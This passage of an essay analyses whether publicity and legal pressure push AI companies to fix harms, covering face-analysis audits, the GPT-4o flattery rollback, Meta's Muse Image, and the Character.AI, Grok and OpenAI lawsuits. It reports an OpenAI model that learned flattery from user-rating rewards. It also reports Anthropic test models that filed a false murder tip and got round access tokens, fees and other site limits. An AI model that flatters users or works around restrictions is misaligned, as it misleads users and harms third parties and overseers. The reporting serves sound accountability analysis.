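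In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this for programs that label a face as male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for a range of skin tones and a high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which Buolamwini and Gebru grouped into lighter and darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through software that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) sold to developers. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that the software got wrong.

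| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A developer who saw only the last column of the table might have thought the products acceptable. The test collections in common use would have made them look better still. In one that the US government had released, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. Applying IBM's error rates from the table to that mix gives an overall error of about 5%, less than half the figure for the parliamentarians, even though the error rate for darker-skinned women is the same.

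Photo quality could also have explained the results, since the pictures from the European parliaments tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits were good and consistent and the members included people from every group. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not attribute the errors to skin colour alone, because certain face shapes, or the ways women in different countries present themselves, could also have been rare in the training pictures.

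Gender Shades followed a practice from computer security, where researchers who find a security flaw warn the manufacturer before they publish. Each of the three companies it tested received the paper on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times named all three in a story on 9 February 2018.

The audit raised both q and a by making the errors public and linking them to named companies. It may also have raised L, because any buyer could now quickly compare the competitors.

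### What happened to the companies it left out

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same portraits. They added Amazon, which was by then selling facial recognition to police, and Kairos, a small firm that had spoken publicly about the first audit's results. The figures are again percentages of faces that the software got wrong.

| | In the first audit? | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
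| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions and greatly reduced their worst error rates. Amazon and Kairos had error rates much like those of the other three a year earlier. Public naming may have caused the repairs, but the comparison can't establish that. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women could have been 50% then, which would make its improvement about as large as Microsoft's, or it could have been 31% all along. The companies also differed in size, customers and how much they had invested, and no one had chosen at random which of them to name.

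The chief architect of IBM's Watson system said in February 2018 that the company had been working on a more balanced model for eight or nine months. If so, the work began in May or June 2017, about half a year before IBM received the paper. Publicity can't have started that work, though it may have sped up the release, which came 66 days after IBM got the results. Microsoft and Megvii took 189 and 190 days, and the audit is a more plausible cause of their releases.

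The repairs may also be narrower than they look. Buolamwini and Gebru had not handed over their collection of portraits, but they had published enough detail for a company to rebuild it and tune its software to it. IBM reported that its new model got only 3.5% of darker-skinned women wrong, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only guesses with a confidence score of at least 99%. Police also use the technology to match a face to a name, not to label it male or female. When a US government laboratory tested 189 algorithms on a matching task in 2019, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

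The audit shows that the companies could have done better sooner. Three of them made large improvements within about six months of seeing the results, so there had been no technical barrier, and the errors had persisted because nobody had made fixing them a priority.

The companies also helped outsiders in this case. Developers buy face-analysis software, and the people in the photographs usually don't, so a misclassified woman is in a similar position to the fishermen downstream of the electroplating works. But the electroplater's customers gained nothing from cleaner waste, whereas developers gained a more accurate product. Fixing the errors for darker-skinned women brought IBM's overall error rate down from 12.1% to 4.4%, an improvement the company could advertise. When the same fix benefits both outsiders and customers, we should expect reputation to protect outsiders better than the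 pollution studies suggest.

Some of the repair work harmed more people, however. IBM and Google each faced a second scandal while trying to fix a cause of the problem, the shortage of varied training pictures. In January 2019 IBM released a million photos of varied faces to train fairer software. It had taken them from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them, and offered to remove pictures only if somebody objected. Later that year journalists reported that contractors collecting face scans for a Google phone had targeted homeless people and students with darker skin, and Google suspended the research.

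### The pauses of 2020

A more accurate program would not have satisfied everyone, because it would also be a better tool for watching people. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was marketing its facial recognition service, Rekognition, to a county for identifying suspects. A petition against such sales gathered 150,000 signatures, and some Amazon employees protested. In July the ACLU tested the software on members of the US Congress, and it wrongly identified 28 of them as criminals. People of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. Testing it on members of Congress was shrewd because the errors then insulted lawmakers, rather than only putting unknown suspects at risk.

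Amazon did not respond as Microsoft and IBM had when researchers named it. After Raji and Buolamwini published their results in January 2019, Amazon's head of AI said that they had misused its facial recognition service, and that the company's own tests had found no difference in accuracy by sex or race. Amazon kept selling the service. In May 2019 some shareholders proposed a ban on sales to governments, but the board opposed the proposal and it failed.

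In May 2020 a police officer killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the United States. In June IBM told Congress that it had stopped developing and selling facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of Rekognition. Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to police and would not do so until a federal law regulated it.

The announcements came after more people had begun to care about the issue and the companies had come to look worse beside their own statements, not after customers had learned something new about the software. The ACLU's test was nearly two years old, and the error rates had been public for well over a year. Critics called Amazon hypocritical for putting a "Black Lives Matter" banner on its home page while it held contracts with police. In Iacobucci's terms, the pressure was closer to stigma than to a reputational sanction. His model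 may still help explain why the announcements came so close together, because once IBM had left the market, any large competitor still selling to police stood out more.

Employees, who are trading partners too, added to the pressure. That June, hundreds of Microsoft employees asked the company to cut ties with the police. In 2018, thousands of Google employees had signed a petition against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, warning that the work would damage the company's brand. Google announced within months that it would not renew the contract. But Amazon's employees also protested in 2018, and the company held out for two more years, so employee pressure doesn't reliably work on its own.

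The pauses also cost little. Wen and Holweg cite a figure of about $3 million for Rekognition's revenue in 2018, roughly one dollar in every 8,600 of the $25.7 billion that Amazon's cloud business took in that year. Amazon had expected sales to government to grow quickly, so the true cost was larger, but it did not threaten the company's survival.

All three companies announced that they would stop selling facial recognition, though Amazon and Microsoft stopped only sales to police. IBM's withdrawal had no end date. Amazon extended its one-year pause indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft's depended on Congress passing a law, and members had proposed several bills. Police could meanwhile turn to other suppliers, and the 189 algorithms in the government's test suggest that there were plenty.

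### Why similar criticism drew different answers

Wen and Holweg used 166 media reports and 48 company documents from 2010 to 2020 to compare how Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Google responded to the criticism of facial recognition. They describe Amazon's response as deflection, because it blamed misuse by police and researchers, and IBM's as improvement, meaning better data and software. They call Microsoft's response validation, because it asked for government regulation and hired a former US attorney general to audit an Israeli facial recognition company it had invested in. The audit found no evidence of the mass surveillance that reporters had alleged, but Microsoft still sold its stake. They call Google's response pre-emption, because it announced in December 2018, eighteen months before the others, that it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked out how to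 prevent abuse.

They offer three hypotheses to explain the differences. Amazon defended the technology because it expected to make money from it. IBM tried to improve its facial recognition and stay in the market because the technology was part of Watson, which was central to its growth plans. Google had a public motto, "Don't be evil", that critics could quote against it.

Three explanations can be made to fit almost any pattern among four companies, and the one for IBM fits badly. IBM removed its face-detection tool from public sale in September 2019 and left the market completely in 2020, while Microsoft and Amazon only paused sales to police. If the technology was central to IBM's plans in 2018, it no longer was by 2020, perhaps because the product wasn't selling. The explanation for Amazon is more convincing, and it agrees with the simple rule that a company resists longer when the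 fix would lose it more future business. Google's motto gave it a reason to act sooner, since a company that has advertised its good character has more to lose when people doubt it.

None of the four seems to have suffered much on the stock market. Wen and Holweg looked at share prices and the tone of news coverage for four weeks before and after the first critical reports, and found short dips but no lasting effect, as expected for companies of this size. Their managers still made costly promises, so they feared either losses too small for investors to notice, such as the departure of some engineers, or something that never happened. Wen and Holweg also warn against applying their findings to smaller firms, whose AI products attract less public attention.

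## Quick reversals by chatbot and image-generator companies, 2022 to 2026

Microsoft took about six months to repair its face-analysis software. In April 2025, OpenAI undid a bad ChatGPT update in about 24 hours because it still had the earlier version and only needed to switch people back. The table compares that reversal with two changes from 2026, one that Meta made under pressure from actors and Instagram users and one that Anthropic made after finding a problem that the police department concerned didn't know about. The day counts start when each fault first reached people outside the company.

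| Case | What went wrong | Who it affected | Days until the change | What the company did | How lasting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulses | ChatGPT users | 3 to a first patch, about 5 to a full reversal | Restored the previous version | Previous version still in use on 2 May, with new tests promised |
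| Meta's Muse Image, July 2026 | Users could make AI pictures of any adult with a public Instagram account | Instagram users, performers above all | 3 | Removed the tagging feature | Image generator stayed, with a version for advertisers to follow |
| Anthropic's tests on real websites, July to October 2026 | A model sent police a false murder tip, and models got round limits on other sites | Police, government agencies and other website owners | 72 before Anthropic found the tip | Stopped the test and cut internet access for internal testing | Internet cut temporary by design |

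### How thumbs-up ratings produced a flatterer

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users complained that the new version was obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

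The fault came from how OpenAI trains its models. A model first learns from a large body of text, then from examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

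In an invented example, someone shows the chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal but 5 on thumbs ratings, because people don't enjoy hearing about the flaw. A flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If thumbs ratings make up a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up two-fifths, the flattering answer does, by 7.2 to 6.8. Once they make up more than a third, training pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody at the company asked for it.

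OpenAI gave a similar explanation, without numbers. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial separately. The company thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback may not have been the only cause.

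In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click records how somebody felt about one answer, usually just after reading it. The same person may tire of the compliments by the end of the week, or follow bad advice and regret it months later, but the click stays the same. This may be why users complained about responses they had voted for. Those who complained may also be different people from those who clicked.

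Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, and its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, people's preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product. Thumbs ratings had probably helped cause the sycophancy, so the trial was a poor way to detect it.

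Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over their impressions. It later called this "the wrong call".

Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

Reputational pressure was about as likely to work here as it ever is. The people affected were ChatGPT's own users, about 500 million a week. They could see the fault and knew OpenAI was responsible, so q and a were both close to 1. The fix cost little because the old version was ready to use. A company that cared only about profit would probably have done the same.

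Preventing a repeat is harder. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over a behaviour problem even if its metrics looked good. These measures deal with the cause, unlike Google's blocked search terms. Anyone could check Google's fix by searching Google Photos for a gorilla. Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's, because only its staff know how often the company has stopped a launch over a tester's unease.

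Publicity may also have improved OpenAI's explanation. Willison (2025) had criticised the first statement as "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which he compared to the reports engineers write after a service failure. OpenAI might have published the second statement even without the publicity, since a full investigation takes longer than a first apology.

### Who made Meta back down

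On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator built into its Meta AI assistant. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person in a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify the people tagged, and that anyone who didn't want to be included had to opt out. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* reported that a CNET reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute, and that the colleague didn't know until someone told her.

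Several groups objected within two days. On Wednesday the talent agency CAA, which had raised concerns on behalf of its clients, called for "clear, documented consent" (Ray, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*, 2026). On Thursday the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members and all other Instagram users how to opt out. The actor Hannah Einbinder had urged people on Instagram to opt out (The Straits Times, *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, 2026). An analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the setting should be opt-in (Baeza Garcia, *Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts*, 2026). The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy.

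Meta at first defended the feature by pointing to protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Alexandr Wang, who runs the laboratory that built it, told Axios that the company was being "thoughtful" about what to do next. On Friday afternoon Meta wrote in a note added to its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

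These critics had different kinds of power. Public Citizen and the Electronic Frontier Foundation did almost no business with Meta that they could withdraw, but they could give reporters quotes and lobby for a law. Allegra Spender, an independent member of the Australian parliament, could cast only one vote on such a law, in one country. She opted out and said she was "really worried", according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026).

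CAA and the union could have cost Meta more. Performers draw people to Instagram, and Meta makes its money by selling those people's attention to advertisers. In that sense actors are suppliers, and an agency or union that advises many of them can influence what they supply. Neither seems to have threatened that performers would leave. The union took the much smaller step of asking people to change a setting, but this showed that it was willing to turn its members against a Meta product.

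Ordinary users could protest by opting out. *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (Veiga, 2026) described a flurry of posts explaining how to do so. This kind of protest avoids the problem that Olson saw in large groups, because people who opt out protect their own likeness whatever everyone else does. Each opt-out also makes the feature slightly less useful by leaving one fewer account to tag. If enough people opt out, the effect on the company is something like a boycott, even if nobody organises one.

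The actors' role fits another of Olson's points, that a member of a group with much more to lose than the others may act alone and benefit everyone. Well-known performers earn money from their faces, and fake pictures can reduce that income. Somebody with 80 followers has much less to lose, but got the same protection on Friday without asking for it.

The critics all spoke up in the same three days, so it is hard to say which of them mattered most. Meta may also have worried about lawsuits over people's likenesses, though its statement mentioned only "feedback".

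Meta gave up little by backing down. It removed one method of making pictures but kept the image generator, including its effects for Instagram Stories and its availability in WhatsApp. PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool preps Muse Image for advertisers* reported that the company still planned to offer the generator to advertisers within weeks.

### A false tip that the police had not noticed

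On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, as though it were a person who might know something about a killing. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Almost nobody could see this happen, unlike the failures at OpenAI and Meta, which were visible to users.

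The tip ended up in the site's records as spam and never reached the officers who assess such reports. Anthropic found it on 28 September during an internal review, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police, who had not known about the tip, called the delay "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve grieving families, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported.

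The report covered other incidents, some on websites of the White House and other US government agencies. Models had exploited basic coding flaws, submitted forms and bypassed requirements for access tokens or fees. Anthropic described most of this as "persistence", meaning that a model that can't finish a task works around a restriction when it should stop. It said the incidents had "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair for a tip that no detective read. If one had read it, the consequences would have fallen on the police and perhaps a family, who had no part in the test.

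The studies of AI incidents found that companies rarely volunteer news like this. The profit rule also predicts silence, at least about the tip on its own, because the harm was small and the victims were third parties. Since the tip was filed as spam, there was almost no chance that anyone would trace it to Anthropic.

A company deciding whether to confess can compare two losses. Let D be the business it loses by disclosing the problem, K the larger amount it loses if other people expose the problem and learn that the company hid it, and p the chance that they do. A company that cares only about profit discloses when

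D < p × K

If getting caught is five times as bad as confessing, confessing is the better choice once the chance of exposure is above 20%. The chance would never be that high for a single spam tip. It might be for a review that turned up many incidents, because any employee who took part could leak it and some of the agencies could have noticed odd traffic on their sites.

The subject was also getting a lot of attention. In July, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had reached real systems during safety testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Hiding further incidents after that would have looked worse. Anthropic may also have thought that its customers value openness, or that the agencies had a right to know. All of these motives would have led to the same report.

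The company that searched its own records and disclosed what it found drew a round of headlines about a fake murder tip. A competitor that never searched would have avoided such headlines, which is a problem for relying on reputation to discipline companies. If customers compare companies, as they do in Iacobucci's model, by the number of incidents disclosed, they will think worst of the company that looked hardest. Disclosure improves a company's reputation only among customers who understand that its competitors may not have looked.

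Anthropic's repairs went well beyond the police site. It shut down the automated test, added a validation step for future ones, and started changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off internet access in all of Claude's internal testing until it could show that its monitoring reliably caught these actions.

### Fixes that are too broad or too narrow

A company in a hurry tends to use whatever fix it already has available, and that fix seldom matches the fault. OpenAI's rollback removed the flattery along with the rest of the update, including the work on memory and fresher data. Anthropic's cut stopped its tests from reaching strangers' websites, but it also made the tests less like the conditions in which many people use AI agents.

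Meta's critics had mostly asked for consent. CAA and the union wanted an opt-in, which would have let people choose whether their friends could tag them. Meta instead removed tagging for everyone, which was probably easier than building a consent system, and few people will have missed a three-day-old feature. But companies also remove things people value, as Microsoft did when it barred Zo from discussing religion.

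Publicity encourages this sort of overcorrection because people whom a product insults or exposes make a better news story than people who lose a useful feature. The harm from too much caution is often spread across many people, each of whom loses only a little.

A fix can also be too narrow. Meta removed the tag, but Muse Image still edits and combines photos that users supply. Somebody can presumably still save a picture from a public Instagram account, upload it and ask for an image of that person as a pirate. The extra effort will deter some people, and Meta no longer advertises this as something fun to do. But the colleague in the CNET test would have much the same complaint, and no setting to prevent it. Meta's protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images would not obviously block a pirate image either.

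OpenAI's fix for GPT-4o had a narrow target. The company restored the earlier version, which nobody was complaining about, and described it as "more balanced". But OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, and had no launch test for it. The earlier version may also have flattered people, only less noticeably.

### When customers like the fault

So far the argument has assumed that customers want the safer product once they know about the problem. With flattery, many of them may not. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and the people in its trial had liked the sycophantic version. For such a fault the company's rule needs another term:

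q × a × L > C + R

R is the business the company loses because some customers preferred the product as it was. Suppose a chatbot's subscribers each pay $240 a year. If 10,000 would leave over a news story about its flattery, but 15,000 would leave because the repaired chatbot seemed cold, the company would lose $2.4 million by keeping the flattery and $3.6 million by removing it. It will keep the flattery even if the repair itself is free and everybody has read the story.

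The risk of bad publicity was evidently not enough to stop OpenAI from releasing an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025. Blatant flattery annoys people, but subtler flattery is more worrying because someone whose chatbot gently agrees with every bad decision may remain a satisfied customer for years. A company that reduces flattery until the complaints stop will end up at the level users don't notice, and there is no reason to think that level is harmless.

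OpenAI's proposed remedies only partly deal with this. It said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which should reflect the views of users who tire of compliments or regret following bad advice, but won't help identify harm to users who never find out the advice was bad. The company also planned to let people choose from several default personalities, within safety limits. This would probably reduce complaints, since users who want frankness could choose it, but those who most want agreement could choose that too.

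User feedback does not capture harm to other people. When a chatbot fuels somebody's anger at a colleague or spouse, the colleague or spouse is also harmed but cannot rate the answer. A better measure of what users want would not help them. OpenAI's promise to let its testers' judgement block a launch might help, because testers can consider how an answer affects people outside the conversation. The company would then sometimes have to hold back a version that its customers prefer.

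## Cases where companies moved only under legal pressure

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in about five days, and Meta dropped its tagging feature in three. Far worse harms took longer to fix. In 2024, parents began suing over chatbots they believed had contributed to their children's deaths. In late 2025, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The main changes at Character.AI, X and OpenAI came after a lawsuit or a regulator's demand. Bad publicity should have worked especially well in these cases, because the victims were identifiable and everyone knew which product was involved.

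### Character.AI's young users

Character.AI lets people talk to millions of AI characters, many of them made by other users. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021 and opened the site to the public in September 2022. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Google had already refused to release Meena, a chatbot De Freitas helped invent there, because it thought the technology was too dangerous.

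In April 2023 an interviewer asked Shazeer why Google had not released LaMDA, a later model. He guessed that large companies weigh "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain from it", and said a startup could move faster. Concern for its reputation may well have held Google back, but the two engineers could leave and build a similar product at a company with almost no reputation to lose.

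The table shows the pressure on Character.AI beside the changes it made. Most of the dates come from Kentucky's complaint.

| Date | Pressure on the company | Change to the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | Press report that young people are "extremely addicted" | Voice calls with characters added |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, 14 (22 October) | Same day: suicide-helpline pop-up, model changes for minors, a notice after an hour's use |
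| November to December 2024 | Journalists find chatbots that encourage anorexia (25 November); two Texas families sue (9 December) | 12 December: minors limited to characters that staff have reviewed |
| March 2025 | Lawsuits continue | Reports to parents on time spent and characters used, but not on what the chats contain |
| May to October 2025 | Judge lets Garcia's suit proceed (May); Texas opens an investigation (August); three more families sue, and a federal regulator questions the company (September) | 29 October: ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, to take effect by 25 November |

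The October 2024 changes can't have been a response to the lawsuit alone, because changing and testing a model takes longer than an afternoon. The company may have expected the suit or known about the risk for some time.

For the next year, minors could still hold open-ended conversations, and the safeguards were easy to avoid. A child could stop the reports to parents by changing an email address. The company didn't check ages, so a child could also open a new account with a false birthdate.

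When Character.AI finally announced the ban, it said it had seen "recent news reports raising questions" and had received questions from regulators (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It would lose about 10% of its 20 million users. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was asking seven companies how their chatbots affected children.

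The ban went much further than the earlier changes but had gaps. According to Kentucky's complaint, the television programme 60 Minutes reported in December 2025 that its researchers had logged in with a false age and clicked past a suicide-help message. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the ban was a "good first step" but left in place the design features that make people, including adults, dependent on the chatbots.

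A bioethics professor at Berkeley feared that some teenagers might harm themselves after suddenly losing a companion they relied on, and she asked California to issue a public warning, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Character.AI did phase in its ban for teenagers, starting with a limit of two hours a day. An earlier fix would have left fewer teenagers attached to the chatbots.

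### Bankruptcy and the sale of the platform

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The accounts don't really support treating the bankruptcy as proof that the law, or public anger, eventually punishes a company that harms children.

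Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff in the first eight months of 2026, according to court papers cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Even if it had earned that much in all eight months and paid no lawyers, it would have ended up about $33 million short. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company told the court its legal costs had contributed to its financial problems, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

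Business partners and employees had put little pressure on Character.AI to change. The Information reported that employees worried about the effect on children before August 2024, when Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company. Many employees later quit, but the company said they left because they doubted it would survive.

A bankrupt company has little future business to protect, so reputation can restrain it only by affecting the price a buyer will pay. When Character.AI went bankrupt, state governments tried to impose conditions on its sale. On 14 October a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Three weeks later, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the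 48-page contract for bidders included none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia.

On 2 December the company named a buyer for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had bid more than $32 million. Disney will pay another $20 million, partly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Adult users' information will move to the buyer with the platform, but under-18s' accounts and data will not, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Excluding minors' data addresses part of what the states had asked about, though the company did not say whether the states had prompted this. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

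### Grok's images of real people

In late 2025, reports appeared that people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. At the start of January, X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. X blamed its users, as Microsoft had partly done over Tay, but Microsoft also took Tay offline.

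On 5 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked X to explain how it was protecting people. X had until 9 January to answer, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). That week X restricted Grok's image generator to paying subscribers. The prime minister's office said the restriction turned "the creation of unlawful images into a premium service" but also proved that X could move quickly when it wanted to, according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*.

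By 12 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images*, 2026). That day, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. It could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater, and could ask a court to have the site blocked in Britain. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) wrote that X had reported new measures to prevent the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation.

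X made the change that mattered within three days of the formal investigation and ten days of Ofcom's first letter, much faster than companies repaired face-analysis software. Its earlier responses were poor. X first threatened users, then restricted the tool to paying subscribers. Requiring payment may have deterred some people because it records their identity, but it did not protect a woman whose photograph a subscriber had.

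### OpenAI and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had isolated him from his family and coached him in self-harm. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025), the suit followed a string of reports about heavy chatbot users who had engaged in harmful behaviour.

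On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a post promising to do better at helping people in crisis, Belanger (2025) reported in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls*. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would add parental controls and send sensitive conversations to a different kind of model. After the FTC's inquiry began, it announced a separate version of ChatGPT for anyone it identified as under 18. The parental controls arrived on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit.

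OpenAI said of its plans that "This work has already been underway", according to *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen suicide lawsuit*. That is plausible, since account linking, alerts and new content rules usually take more than a week to design. But work can be under way for a long time without a release date, and the lawsuit may have mainly affected that date.

Parents can use the controls to limit sensitive content, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects possible distress in their child. Reuters' *OpenAI to bring parental controls in ChatGPT after California teen's suicide* (2025) reported that the controls work only if the parent and the teenager both agree to link their accounts. A teenager who is hiding something from a parent has a reason to refuse. The separate version for under-18s doesn't require that agreement,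 but it relies on OpenAI guessing ages correctly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, while the Raine lawsuit was still unresolved, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

The flattering update is a useful comparison because it involved the same company and product in the same year. But the danger to teenagers in crisis was much harder for outsiders to see than the flattery, and OpenAI had to build a remedy instead of restoring an old version. Some of the extra delay therefore came from engineering work and would have happened however much OpenAI feared for its reputation.

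### Why outrage was not enough

Much of the harm took place in private. A mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that Character.AI chatbots had manipulated and sexually exploited her son for months, although she limited his screen time and kept him off social media. She found out only after searching his phone. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died in November 2023, had mentioned suicide to the app 55 times, and the app never alerted her parents, according to the 60 Minutes report. Her parents sued almost two years after her death.

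The only records of these conversations were on the children's phones and the company's computers. Several reporters posed as children to test chatbots, but reporters can't see what a chatbot has told real children. So q, the chance that a harm becomes public, is very low until a family goes to court and publishes the messages.

People posted the Grok images on a public network, so secrecy does not explain that case. One woman said users had made more than 100 such images of her, Polskie Radio reported.

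The harmful features also brought in business. In September 2024, Character.AI's interim chief executive told staff that growth had slowed partly because children had gone back to school, according to The Information. A company that relies on children for growth will be reluctant to ban them. If under-18s brought in revenue in proportion to their numbers, losing 10% of users would have cost at most about $530,000 a month, or $6.4 million a year. The true cost was probably higher, because some children had lied about their age and investors value a young company by its growth.

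Users who were attached to the products resisted the changes. Some adult ChatGPT users responded to the new restrictions by demanding "treat us like adults", and 404 Media described a similar backlash at Character.AI, where a user called a replacement model "lobotomized". Their complaints had some merit, because many of them had not been harmed and were losing something they enjoyed.

Attachment also undermines the assumption in Iacobucci's model that disappointed customers will leave. Sewell Setzer paid $9.99 a month for the product. According to his mother's lawsuit, he wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the character he felt he loved. His attachment was both the harm and the reason he didn't leave. His parents would have left, but they weren't using the product.

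Elon Musk, who owns X, accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". An owner who sees criticism as a political attack may not mind losing customers who agree with the criticism, and may even gain his supporters' approval by refusing to give in. L has to be very large to change such an owner's behavior. But a court order that blocks the site removes even customers who had no wish to leave.

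Legal pressure adds another term to the company's rule. Let F be what the company expects to lose through fines, damages and official blocks. It then makes the change when

q × a × L + F > C + R

where C is the cost of the fix and R the business the company loses by making it. F can be large even when customers stay loyal. Kentucky's suit, for example, seeks up to $2,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. About 3,200 violations would cost as much as the $6.4 million a year that Character.AI might have lost by banning minors, and Kentucky is one fairly small state.

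### Did the publicity cause the lawsuits?

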